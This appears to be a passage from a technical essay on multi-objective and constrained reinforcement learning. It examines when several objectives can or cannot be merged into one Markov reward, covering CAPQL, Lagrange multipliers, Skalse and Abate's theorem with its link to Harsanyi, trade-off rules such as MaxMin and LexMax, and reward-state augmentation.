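The robot still switches abruptly near w = 0.5 when α is small, but a large α makes it run Slow more than a quarter of the time even if the owner cares only about performance. Lu and colleagues also found that, in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 made training more stable but lowered the final performance.

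The bonus also changes what the weights mean. An owner who wants (8, 2) needs the robot to use Fast 80% of the time. That takes a weight of 0.569 when α is 1 and 0.507 when α is 0.1, and neither number follows from how much the owner values battery charge. The bonus is also not a Markov reward, because it depends on how likely the agent was to take each action, not just on the state and the action taken. CAPQL is a practical repair, but it does not show that a weighted sum of the original rewards was enough.

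In tests on four simulated robots, CAPQL had higher average scores than earlier methods at randomly drawn weights. These scores are weak evidence about tie-breaking, because they are weighted sums, and every point on a flat edge has the same weighted sum at the weights that produce the tie. The small two-state example is better evidence. CAPQL's estimates there covered the whole front and were nearly perfect at α = 0.5.

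Later results are less favourable to CAPQL. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* compared it with the paper's own method on a simulated humanoid with two objectives. CAPQL reached a hypervolume of 169,000, against 403,000 for the paper's method, and its sparsity of 0 suggests that it had collapsed to a single policy. The proof guarantees that each set of weights has one optimum, but not that a neural network will find it.

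### A constraint that calls for a coin

Ties are a bigger problem when a designer states one of the goals as a constraint. The solution to a constrained decision process is the policy with the highest expected return on one reward, r₀, among those whose expected returns on the other rewards stay above set thresholds. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or go right, and in the right state it can only stay.

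| State and action | r₀ | r₁ | r₀ + r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, go right | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The expected return on r₁ must be at least 0. Let the discount factor be 0, so that only the first reward counts, and let the agent start in the left state with probability 0.75. If it stays left with probability p, its expected returns are

J₀ = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

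J₁ = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5.

The constraint J₁ ≥ 0 requires p to be at least 2/3. Since J₀ falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 2/3, which gives J₀ = 0.5. Of the two deterministic policies, always going right earns 1 but breaks the constraint, with J₁ = −0.5. Always staying meets the constraint but earns only 0.25, the lowest J₀ of any policy. Allowing only deterministic policies therefore halves the highest J₀ achievable under the constraint.

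The best p also depends on where the agent is likely to start. If the probability of starting on the left is 0.6 instead of 0.75, the best p drops to 1/3. An ordinary decision process always has one policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, but this constrained one does not.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

A common way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a term of the reward. The designer multiplies r₁ by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the agent on r₀ + λr₁. This is a weighted sum again, with λ as the price of r₁ in units of r₀. In Szepesvári's example the merged expected return is

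J₀ + λJ₁ = 1 − 0.5λ + 0.75p(λ − 1).

| Multiplier | Best p | J₀ | J₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | Any | From 0.25 to 1 | From −0.5 to 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent always goes right and breaks the constraint if the multiplier is below 1, and always stays and earns the minimum if it is above 1. At the optimal multiplier, which is exactly 1, the last term vanishes, so every policy scores 0.5. In the left state, the merged reward is then 0 for both staying and going right, so the agent has no reason to choose p = 2/3 over any other value.

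The constrained optimum maximises the merged return at the optimal multiplier, and the maximum, 0.5, is what the constrained optimum earns. This leads people to expect the method to work, but a policy that maximises the merged return need not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it must the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary solver can always return a deterministic policy, and here both deterministic policies are wrong.

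He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays, so "always rock" is a best reply to Bob's strategy, but it is still a bad strategy because Bob could switch to paper. Alice needs a strategy that remains safe when Bob may respond. Similarly, the constrained problem needs a policy that would still do well if someone chose the multiplier again. At p = 0 the constraint fails, so raising λ would lower the merged return, whereas at p = 2/3 the constraint holds with equality and changing λ has no effect.

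Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step splits its time equally between the three places, which is optimal. But with both multipliers at their optimal value of 1, the merged reward is the same everywhere, so an agent that stays in one region forever scores as well as one that patrols. Algorithms that keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent acts can avoid this failure.

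Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis looks limiting for problems with constraints. The merged reward makes the wanted policy optimal, which meets the weakest standard for expressing a goal. But it also makes every other policy optimal, so the agent learns nothing about the constraint from it.

### When a coin toss is unacceptable

Some designers cannot use random policies, however good the expected returns. Szepesvári imagines a website where a die decides what each customer sees, and this raises problems of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make results reproducible, but he thinks the other two problems would remain. Grand-Clément has the same worry about healthcare, where someone would have to explain to practitioners that a random number generator had helped choose a treatment. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for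 Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

If the robot's owner rules out mixtures, Balanced at (4, 4) is back on the Pareto front, and again no weights select it.

Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. A robot that alternates between Fast and Slow days also averages (5, 5). The patrolling agent can repeat a cycle of two steps in one region, one at the base, two in the other region and one at the base, which gives each place a third of its time. Anyone can check such a schedule in advance. But the merged reward still doesn't single it out, and memory doesn't help when the agent makes only one decision, as in Szepesvári's example.

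Ruling out both randomness and memory also makes constrained problems harder to solve. When random policies are allowed, the designer can search over occupancy measures, which makes the constraints linear, and linear programming solves the problem efficiently. With deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, even checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this check would yield one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

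Szepesvári explains the proof, which is due to Eugene Feinberg (2000). It starts from a known hard problem: given a network of N points joined by one-way arrows, decide whether some round trip visits every point exactly once. Turn each point into a state and each arrow into an action, and pay the agent 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. An agent that comes back every m steps earns

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

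Two further constraints together require the return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy can meet them only by coming back after exactly N steps, which requires visiting every point once. Determining whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints therefore answers the question about the round trip.

With four points and γ = 0.5, the required return is 1.067. Coming back every three steps earns 1.143, and never coming back earns 1. If the network allows both, a random policy can mix them to earn exactly 1.067 without making the full round trip, so the proof does not carry over to random policies.

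With a single constraint, the designer can easily check whether any policy meets it by maximising the constrained return on its own and seeing whether it reaches the threshold. Finding the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint is still NP-hard, but for tasks with a fixed number of steps, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes. The algorithm does not extend to two or more constraints, where even finding one deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

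## The theorem that only weighted sums can be turned into one reward

The failures described so far are failures of weighted sums, but Skalse and Abate prove that no other scalar reward does better when the reward must rank every policy correctly. This holds even though a designer can give each state and action a number unrelated to performance or battery charge.

Their Theorem 1 concerns any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on k objectives. Suppose some scalar Markov reward R produces the same ranking, with the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. Then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, also produces that ranking, though the weights may be zero or negative. So if no weighted sum reproduces a designer's ranking, no Markov reward does.

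The theorem holds only if the rule treats two policies as equal whenever they have the same k expected returns. Skalse and Abate's formal definition is looser and allows a rule that ignores the k returns and ranks policies by some additional reward. The theorem is false for such a rule. They exclude these rules only in the proof, where they assume that the return under R is a function of J₁, …, Jₖ.

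### The proof

In slightly simplified form, the argument has four steps.

1. Each policy has an occupancy measure η, and its expected returns are R · η, R₁ · η, …, Rₖ · η.
2. If two policies earn the same return on each of the k objectives, the rule ranks them equal. R gives the same ranking, so they also earn the same return under R. In symbols, let d be the difference between their occupancy measures. If Rᵢ · d = 0 for every i, then R · d = 0.
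3. The same implication holds for every direction d in the flat space that the occupancy measures span. To see this, take a policy whose occupancy measure η lies in the interior of the polytope. If α is small enough, η + αd is the occupancy measure of another policy. The implication therefore holds for αd, and so for d.
4. A linear function that is zero whenever k other linear functions are all zero must be a weighted sum of those k. So R · d = w₁R₁ · d + … + wₖRₖ · d for every direction d.

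Measuring every policy's difference from one fixed policy then gives

J(π) = c + w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π).

The constant c is the same for all policies, so it does not affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate leave it out, but it is needed in general, because adding 1 to every reward raises every expected return by 1/(1 − γ) without changing the ranking. The theorem holds despite this error.

The robot's three modes, Fast (10, 0), Slow (0, 10) and Balanced (4, 4), show how far a reward can seem to be from a weighted sum. Suppose the robot chooses a mode once each morning, and the designer pays 0 for Balanced and −1 for the other two. This reward makes Balanced optimal, which no positive weights can do. It is nevertheless equal to

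4 − 0.5 × performance − 0.5 × battery,

which gives −1 for Fast, −1 for Slow and 0 for Balanced. The reward selects Balanced only by penalising both of the things the owner wants.

### One interior point is enough

Skalse and Abate justify the third step with a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open in the flat space around it. In an open set, a small enough step in any direction from any point stays inside the set. But the occupancy measures of all policies form a closed polytope, which includes its faces and corners, so the lemma is false unless all policies have the same occupancy measure. For example, a robot that can stay at its charger or leave for good makes between 1 and 10 discounted visits to the charger, depending on its policy. From 5.5 visits, a small step up or down stays within this range, but from 10, any step up leaves it.

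The lemma they cite comes from their earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where it covers only policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. The claim is true for those policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also has this narrower version.

The third step is easy to repair. Skalse and Abate start it from an arbitrary policy, which might lie on the boundary, but starting from an interior point makes it valid. One such point is enough, because a linear function changes by the same amount along a given direction from any starting point. If every state is reachable, a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability gives such a point. The proof doesn't need the lemma, because a convex polytope always has an interior point within the flat space it spans.

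### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist Harsanyi proved a closely related result about how a society should combine its members' preferences. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, a condition now called Pareto indifference. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

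*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example to explain where the sum comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so each is indifferent between the lotteries and society must be too. If two coconuts count as zero, pleasing both people must therefore be worth as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone.

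Harsanyi's theorem becomes Theorem 1 when objectives replace people, the designer replaces society, and policies, which are in effect lotteries over runs, replace lotteries over outcomes. Skalse and Abate call this generalisation non-trivial because Harsanyi's theorem, as they state it, assumes finitely many outcomes and quantifies over all lotteries, and it does not hold in general without these two assumptions. In their setting, the number of possible runs may be infinite, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over runs.

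An older result deals with both obstacles. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) proves that if the attainable combinations of values form a convex set, Pareto indifference implies that the overall value is a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant. The proof does not require a limit on the number of outcomes or access to every lottery. Mixing policies mixes their expected returns, so the attainable combinations of J, J₁, …, Jₖ form a convex set, and Theorem 1 follows directly.

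De Meyer and Mongin also determine the signs of the weights. The weights can be non-negative exactly when the designer never ranks a policy below another that it matches or beats on every objective. They can all be positive exactly when the designer also ranks every policy strictly above those it dominates. Theorem 1 requires neither condition. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers the plain indifference condition because, if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, society may want to do the opposite of what the sociopath prefers.

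### Four rules and their exceptions

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules for trading off objectives, and three of them fail a simple test. Suppose the robot uses Fast with probability p and Slow otherwise. Under any Markov reward, the expected return of this mixture is the average of the returns of Fast and Slow, weighted by their probabilities, so it can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as p increases.

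| Probability of Fast | Performance, battery | MaxMin: lower return | MaxSat: thresholds met | ConSat: place | LexMax: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | (2, 8) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | (4, 6) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | (5, 5) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | (6, 4) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | (8, 2) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

In the table, MaxSat has a threshold of 4 on each objective, ConSat maximises performance with a floor of 4 on battery, and LexMax puts performance first.

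**MaxMin** ranks policies by their lowest expected return on any objective. It gives Fast and Slow 0 each and the half-and-half mixture 5. A Markov reward that gives Fast and Slow equal returns must give every mixture of them that same return, so it can't rank the half-and-half mixture higher.

Smoothing the rule does not make it expressible as one reward. Skalse and Abate define a soft version that averages the returns with weights proportional to e^(−αJᵢ), so that lower returns count for more. With α = 0.1, it gives Fast and Slow about 2.7 each and the half-and-half mixture 5, the same pattern that no single reward can produce. It approaches the plain average, which is a weighted sum, only as α shrinks to 0.

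The exception the paper lists for MaxMin is a task in which one objective's return is never above any of the others, so that objective alone determines the ranking. The paper omits a second exception, where two objectives rank all policies the same way. If J₂ = 2J₁ and J₁ ranges from −1 to 1, neither return is always the lower one, but MaxMin still ranks policies exactly as J₁ does.

Their intuition for why MaxMin fails is also doubtful. They imagine an agent that can collect one unit of either reward at each step, and suggest that its best choice may depend on how much of each it already has. But MaxMin as they define it compares expected returns, and a memoryless agent can achieve the best possible result by tossing a fair coin at every step. What the agent has collected so far matters only if the designer applies MaxMin to each run separately. MaxMin fails here because its best policy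 is a mixture, and no Markov reward gives a mixture a higher expected return than every policy in it.

**MaxSat** counts how many objectives reach their thresholds, like a degree rule that counts passed exams and ignores the marks. (The printed definition has the inequality reversed, but the explanation beside it is clear.) If two policies have different expected returns, the designer can mix them to get any return in between, whereas the count takes only a few values. MaxSat can therefore be expressed as one reward only if every threshold is either met by all policies or missed by all of them. All policies then tie, and a reward of 0 everywhere is enough.

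**ConSat** maximises one return subject to a floor on another. It extends a constrained decision process to a full ranking by ordering the policies that miss the floor by how close they come to it. As the robot uses Fast more often, its policy ranks higher until the battery return falls to the floor of 4, then drops below every mixture that meets the floor. A single reward can reproduce a ConSat ranking only when no policy reaches the floor, every policy clears it, or the two objectives rank all policies alike. In each of these cases, one of the two rewards gives the right ranking by itself.

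**LexMax** ranks the objectives in strict order of priority. It compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, then the third, and so on, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. In the table, its places improve steadily with p, so the mixtures of Fast and Slow do not rule it out. On those mixtures alone, more performance always means less battery, and a reward for performance gives the right ranking.

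Adding Balanced brings out the problem. Using Fast 40% of the time and Slow the rest gives (4, 6), which beats Balanced at (4, 4) on the tie-break. Now let the robot use Balanced most of the time and Fast with a small probability λ, which gives (4 + 6λ, 4 − 4λ). LexMax ranks this above (4, 6) for every positive λ, because its performance is slightly higher. If a unit of performance is worth W units of battery, a weighted sum agrees only if

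W > 1/(3λ) + 2/3.

For λ = 0.01 the weight must exceed 34, and for λ = 0.001 it must exceed 334. No finite weight is large enough for every λ. An infinite weight would mean ignoring battery altogether, so (4, 4) and (4, 6) would tie.

Skalse and Abate's general proof uses an earlier result by Skalse and three co-authors. If two rewards each rank some policies above others, and never rank any pair in opposite orders, they rank all policies identically. A reward that respected the top-priority objective would therefore rank policies exactly as that objective does, and could not break its ties. A single reward can express LexMax only when each objective is constant, or ranks policies in the same order as the first non-constant objective, or in exactly the reverse order.

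Strict priority breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no real-valued function, whether or not it comes from a Markov reward, can represent some strict-priority rankings. With Balanced available, each performance level strictly between 0 and 10 allows a range of battery levels, so each would need its own interval of scores, separate from the others. There are uncountably many performance levels, but the number line has room for only countably many separate intervals.

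### Conditions the theorem relies on

The ranking in Theorem 1 must include random policies. Suppose the robot has both versions of Balanced, at (4, 4) and at (6, 6), and its owner never lets it randomise. MaxMin scores the four modes 0, 0, 4 and 6. The designer can set the reward for choosing each mode equal to its score, and this ranks all four correctly.

No weighted sum does the same. Fast and Slow tie only if both weights equal some number w, and the scores are then 10w, 10w, 8w and 12w. If w is positive, the mode at (4, 4) falls below Fast, and if w is negative, the mode at (6, 6) does. So a reward that isn't a weighted sum can sometimes reproduce a non-linear trade-off among deterministic policies, though here the designer had to evaluate each mode first. This works less often in longer tasks, because many policies share the same actions, and changing the reward for one action changes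 the return of every policy that takes it.

Allowing policies with memory does not weaken the theorem. As Subramani and colleagues point out, if a reward cannot rank memoryless policies correctly, it cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them.

All the objectives must share one discount factor. Pitis gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The designer simply adds the two returns:

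| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and again prefers to wait a day, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Under a Markov reward with one discount factor, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past. Here a plan that changes after the first day beats both constant plans, so a Markov reward cannot always represent even a plain sum when the discount factors differ. Pitis notes that this problem disappears when the discount factors are equal.

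The theorem also rules out less as the number of objectives grows. If the designer counts the visits to each state-action pair as a separate objective, the k expected returns are the entries of the occupancy measure. Every Markov reward is then a weighted sum of the objectives, and the theorem rules out nothing beyond what the linearity of expected returns already does. The theorem matters in practice for tasks with a few objectives that people care about, such as speed and battery charge.

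### When only the best policy matters

Theorem 1 is about the whole ranking of policies, but many designers would be satisfied with a reward that only gets the optimal policy right. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because training seldom finds the optimal policy.

Suppose an owner wants both returns to be at least 4. Balanced meets this goal, and it is the only optimal policy under the reward of 0 for Balanced and −1 for the other modes. But suppose training falls short of Balanced and the choice is between two mixtures. Half Fast and half Slow gives (5, 5), which meets both thresholds, but its reward is −1. Half Fast and half Balanced has a higher reward, −0.5, even though it gives (7, 2) and misses one threshold. Training would therefore favour the mixture that doesn't meet the owner's goal.

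Subramani and colleagues add that a full ranking of policies holds strictly more information than a division into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it picks up every difference in what two kinds of reward can express. But that sensitivity also makes it the easiest test to fail, because a reward can fail by misordering two policies that nobody would ever use, or two that are almost the same. If the robot's weighted sum counts a unit of performance 1,000 times as much as a unit of battery, it contradicts LexMax only when two policies differ in performance by less than 0.01. It still breaks exact ties in performance correctly, and few owners would mind the remaining errors.

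Theorem 1 concerns only exact agreement, so it does not distinguish this near miss from the much worse failure with MaxMin, where no Markov reward can rank the best mixture above both Fast and Slow. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer could lose by approximating a multi-objective task with a scalar reward.

How much the objection helps depends on the rule. For MaxMin and ConSat, the robot's best policies are the mixtures at (5, 5) and (6, 4) respectively, and a Markov reward can make these optimal only in a tie with Fast and Slow. So even a designer who wants only the optimum can't use such a reward to guarantee it, unless the robot is not allowed to randomise. For MaxSat with thresholds of 4, the deterministic policy Balanced meets both thresholds, and a reward can make it the only optimal policy.

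For LexMax, a large enough weight on performance always works in a finite problem. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the best performance exceeds the next best by some positive gap δ. If the battery return varies by at most B, any weight W above B/δ is enough. Compared with a policy that has the best performance, a deterministic policy that performs worse loses at least Wδ and gains at most B. The deterministic policy with the highest weighted sum therefore has the best performance and, among the policies that tie on performance, the highest battery return.

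The required weight depends on the environment. With the robot's three modes, δ is 6 and B is 10, so a weight of 2 is enough to select Fast. If an engineer then adds a mode at (9.9, 9), the robot switches to it, because at a weight of 2 it scores 28.8 and Fast scores 20. Strict priority still requires Fast, and for the robot to choose it again, the weight would have to exceed 90. Similarly, Skalse and Abate note that a designer needs some advance knowledge of the highest returns the environment allows in order to approximate strict priority with weights.

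## Trade-offs that depend on what has already been accumulated

MaxMin and the other rules that Skalse and Abate test all compare expected returns. An owner may care more about how each day turns out. Suppose the parcel robot tosses a coin every morning to choose between Fast (10, 0) and Slow (0, 10). Its returns average (5, 5), but every day it either ends with a flat battery or delivers nothing. Balanced (4, 4) has a lower average but avoids both outcomes every day.

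### Averaging before or after applying the rule

Let G be the vector of returns from one run and u the trade-off rule, here the smaller of the two returns. We compute the utility of expected returns (SER), u(E[G]), by averaging each objective's return over runs and then applying u. We compute the expected utility of returns (ESR), E[u(G)], by applying u to each run and then averaging the results.

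| Policy | Returns on a single day | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between Fast and Slow | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss scores higher than Balanced if the owner averages the days before judging them, but lower if the owner judges each day separately. A weighted sum would give each option the same score either way, so this choice matters only for non-linear rules.

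The right order depends on how often the policy runs and who bears the result. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes many video-editing jobs a day with a patient who is treated once. The company can reasonably look at average power use and delay, but the patient gains nothing from a good average over other patients.

A policy that scores well on average returns may still do badly in individual runs. If u is concave, meaning that it rewards balance or has diminishing returns, the expected utility of returns is never higher than the utility of expected returns. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that the expected utility can be as low as zero even for a policy that maximizes the utility of expected returns, as in the coin toss.

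The same reversal occurs in an example from *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), where the rule is the logarithm of the product of two returns rather than their minimum. An even mix of two specialised actions scores log 25 when the rule is applied to average returns and log 9 when it is applied to single runs, while a middle action scores log 16 in both cases.

Judging single runs also removes the reason no Markov reward could express MaxMin. A mixture of policies now scores the average of its parts' scores, so it can never beat the best of them. However, a Markov reward can still fail if the best policy needs memory.

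### A rule for every step

Applying u to the vector reward at each step and adding up the results gives an ordinary Markov reward, but it can rank plans differently from applying u to the accumulated totals. If the robot earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1), the sum of the minima is 0, while the minimum of the sums is 1. If it instead earns (0.4, 0.4) twice, the step-by-step rule gives 0.8 and ranks this plan above the alternating one, although the alternating plan leaves the owner with more of both.

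A step-by-step rule is right for some tasks. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car hitting something. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash.

For other harms, the total matters as well. Mertens and colleagues set up a problem in which three workers of different skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxin over 30 days. Smooth utility functions penalise doses above roughly 25 a day or 400 a month. With the step-by-step rule, the agent learned to keep workers on the tasks that suited their skill. The most skilled worker therefore did the most toxic task and received a dose of about 17.5 a day, which is well under the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month.

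The same experiment is weaker evidence about the two orders of averaging. The algorithm that scored single months rotated the workers and kept each near 400, while the one that scored average months spared two workers and left much of the toxic work to the least skilled one. Mertens and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. But by their formula, a worker at 400 adds 0.5 to the utility, so the rotation scores about 1.5. Leaving the least skilled worker on the worst task every day scores about 1.98, ignoring the random variation in doses, which is too small to close the gap. The rotation therefore seems to be suboptimal under both criteria, and the difference probably comes from the learning algorithms.

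### When the agent needs memory

Suppose that each morning the robot randomly finds either a parcel at the door, worth (1, 0), or a free charger, worth (0, 1). In both cases it then goes to the same junction, where it chooses between a delivery worth (1, 0) and a charge worth (0, 1). The run ends there, and rewards are not discounted. The owner again judges the robot by the smaller of the two returns.

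| Policy at the junction | Possible returns | Expected returns | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a fair coin | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose whatever the morning did not bring | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Only a robot that remembers the morning can get (1, 1) every day. Without memory, its choice at the junction earns the reward it didn't get in the morning exactly half the time, whatever probabilities it uses. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use the same structure with rewards of 4 instead of 1. Their agent scores 4 with memory and 2 without.

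No Markov reward can express the owner's preference here. The coin toss and the policy with memory visit the junction equally often and take each action there equally often, so they have the same occupancy measure. Although one wastes half the owner's days, both therefore have the same expected return under every Markov reward.

The table also clears up a common confusion. On expected returns the fair coin already scores 1, and memory adds nothing. In general, since some stationary policy matches the expected returns of any policy with memory, a rule on expected returns never needs memory, as long as the objectives share a discount factor and the agent may randomise. (In a task with a fixed number of steps, the time left has to count as part of the state.)

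The literature often blurs the distinction between rules on the returns of a single run and rules on expected returns. Skalse and Abate define MaxMin on expected returns, but their intuition for why it fails fits the single-run rule. Vamplew and Foale remark in a footnote that rules on expected returns can need memory too, and Mertens and colleagues add memory under both criteria. They are right about deterministic policies. A robot that may not choose at random at the junction scores 0.5 on expected returns without memory and 1 with it.

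Kim and colleagues show the difference in a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. They trained it with a concave utility that favours balance between the groups. When they applied the utility to each episode's total rewards, the taxi served both groups in every episode. When they applied it to the average over episodes, the taxi served only one group per episode and varied which. In one state they examine, the taxi has already served the first group three times. The policy for single episodes switches to the second group, while the policy for averages continues with the first because its choice doesn't depend on what the taxi has earned.

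Past rewards can reverse a preference between two futures. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the agent ranks outcomes by the product of the two returns and can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0). With nothing accumulated, the products are 1 and 0, so the agent prefers (1, 1). If it has already accumulated (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it prefers (10, 0).

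The same problem can arise in a deterministic environment. In another of their examples, a taxi has three time slots and starts in neighbourhood A. It can serve A three times for (3, 0), serve A once and then drive to B and serve it once for (1, 1), or drive straight to B and serve it twice for (0, 2). To get (1, 1), the taxi must serve a passenger in A and then leave, so a deterministic policy based only on its location cannot produce this plan. Vamplew and Foale list deterministic environments among the cases where a policy may not need the accumulated reward. The taxi example shows that a policy can safely ignore it only if the state also includes the time, or if the agent never returns to a state with a different accumulated reward.

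### Putting the running total into the state

The standard fix is to include the accumulated reward in the state. The robot at the junction is then in one of two states, "junction, with (1, 0) so far" or "junction, with (0, 1) so far", and a policy that depends only on the current state can choose a different action in each.

The reward has to change as well. Let Aₜ be the total before step t, so that A₀ = 0 and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + rₜ. Kim and colleagues pay the agent the change in utility at each step, u(Aₜ₊₁) − u(Aₜ). Over a run of n steps the payments are

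[u(A₁) − u(A₀)] + [u(A₂) − u(A₁)] + … + [u(Aₙ) − u(Aₙ₋₁)] = u(Aₙ) − u(0).

Every intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so only the utility of the whole run and a constant remain. Kim and colleagues remove the constant by setting the first scalar reward to the full utility of the first step's reward. Maximising the expected sum of these scalar rewards is the same as maximising E[u(G)]. In the example, the scalar reward in the morning is 0, because the smaller return is still 0. At the junction, it is 1 for the complementary action and 0 for the other.

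A designer could also give the whole utility as a single reward at the end of the run, but the agent would then get no signal before that. If the owner discounts the returns, the total must add up discounted rewards, and the learning algorithm must not discount the changes in utility again. Otherwise the terms no longer cancel, and the agent overvalues early gains.

If u is a weighted sum, the change in utility at step t is w · rₜ. This doesn't depend on the total accumulated so far, so the agent doesn't need to track it.

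*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that, even with the running total in the state, its reduction to ordinary expected reward works only for objectives that are expected utilities. With discounting, the objective's ranking must also stay the same when every return is multiplied by the discount factor. MaxMin on expected returns, which maximizes the smaller of two expected returns, is not an expected utility, because choosing between two policies by coin toss can score higher than either policy alone. Memory therefore cannot turn this objective into a single reward.

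### What the larger state costs

The number of states grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the agent tracks each total to the nearest whole unit from 0 to 99, every original state becomes 10,000 states with two objectives and ten billion with five. Kim and colleagues note that when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, those recordings must cover the accumulated totals as well as the original states and actions, and that gaps in this coverage limit what the agent can achieve.

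Vamplew and Foale point out a drawback that earlier work had overlooked. An agent whose policy depends on the running total of its rewards needs to receive them for as long as it operates, even after it stops learning, whereas an ordinary agent needs them only while it learns. This is not a problem in video games or online trading, but researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids often measure success with thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers that they would not install in a customer's home. The sensors can also fail, and the robot could not then follow its policy even though it could still see its surroundings.

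Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards from what the agent can observe. This can go wrong if the agent learns with true rewards and switches to predictions afterwards. Suppose one route gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance and then lets the agent choose the complement, while a safe route always gives (3, 3). With true rewards, the uncertain route is better because the agent scores 4 every time. But a reward model can predict only the average, (2, 2), for the uncertain step, which doesn't show which reward the agent is missing. The agent then scores 2 on average, less than the 3 it would get from the safe route. They therefore recommend that designers who expect to lose access to the true rewards train the agent on the model's predictions from the start.

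The parcel robot would have little difficulty, since it can read its battery gauge and count its deliveries. It would have more difficulty if the owner measured performance by customer ratings that came in a week later.

### What recent algorithms guarantee

Peng and colleagues give the clearest guarantee for the expected utility of returns. Their algorithm, RAVI, works backwards from the end of the run. Let V(s, A, k) be the best expected utility from state s with total A and k steps left. With no steps left, V is simply u(A). Otherwise

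V(s, A, k) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, A + r(s, a), k − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r(s, a) is discounted if the returns are. To keep the number of totals finite, RAVI rounds each one down to a multiple of a step size. Peng and colleagues prove that for a smooth utility and a fine enough step size, the policy comes within any chosen error of the optimum. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but exponential in the number of objectives. Smoothness matters because a rule with a sharp threshold could turn a tiny rounding error into a large loss of utility.

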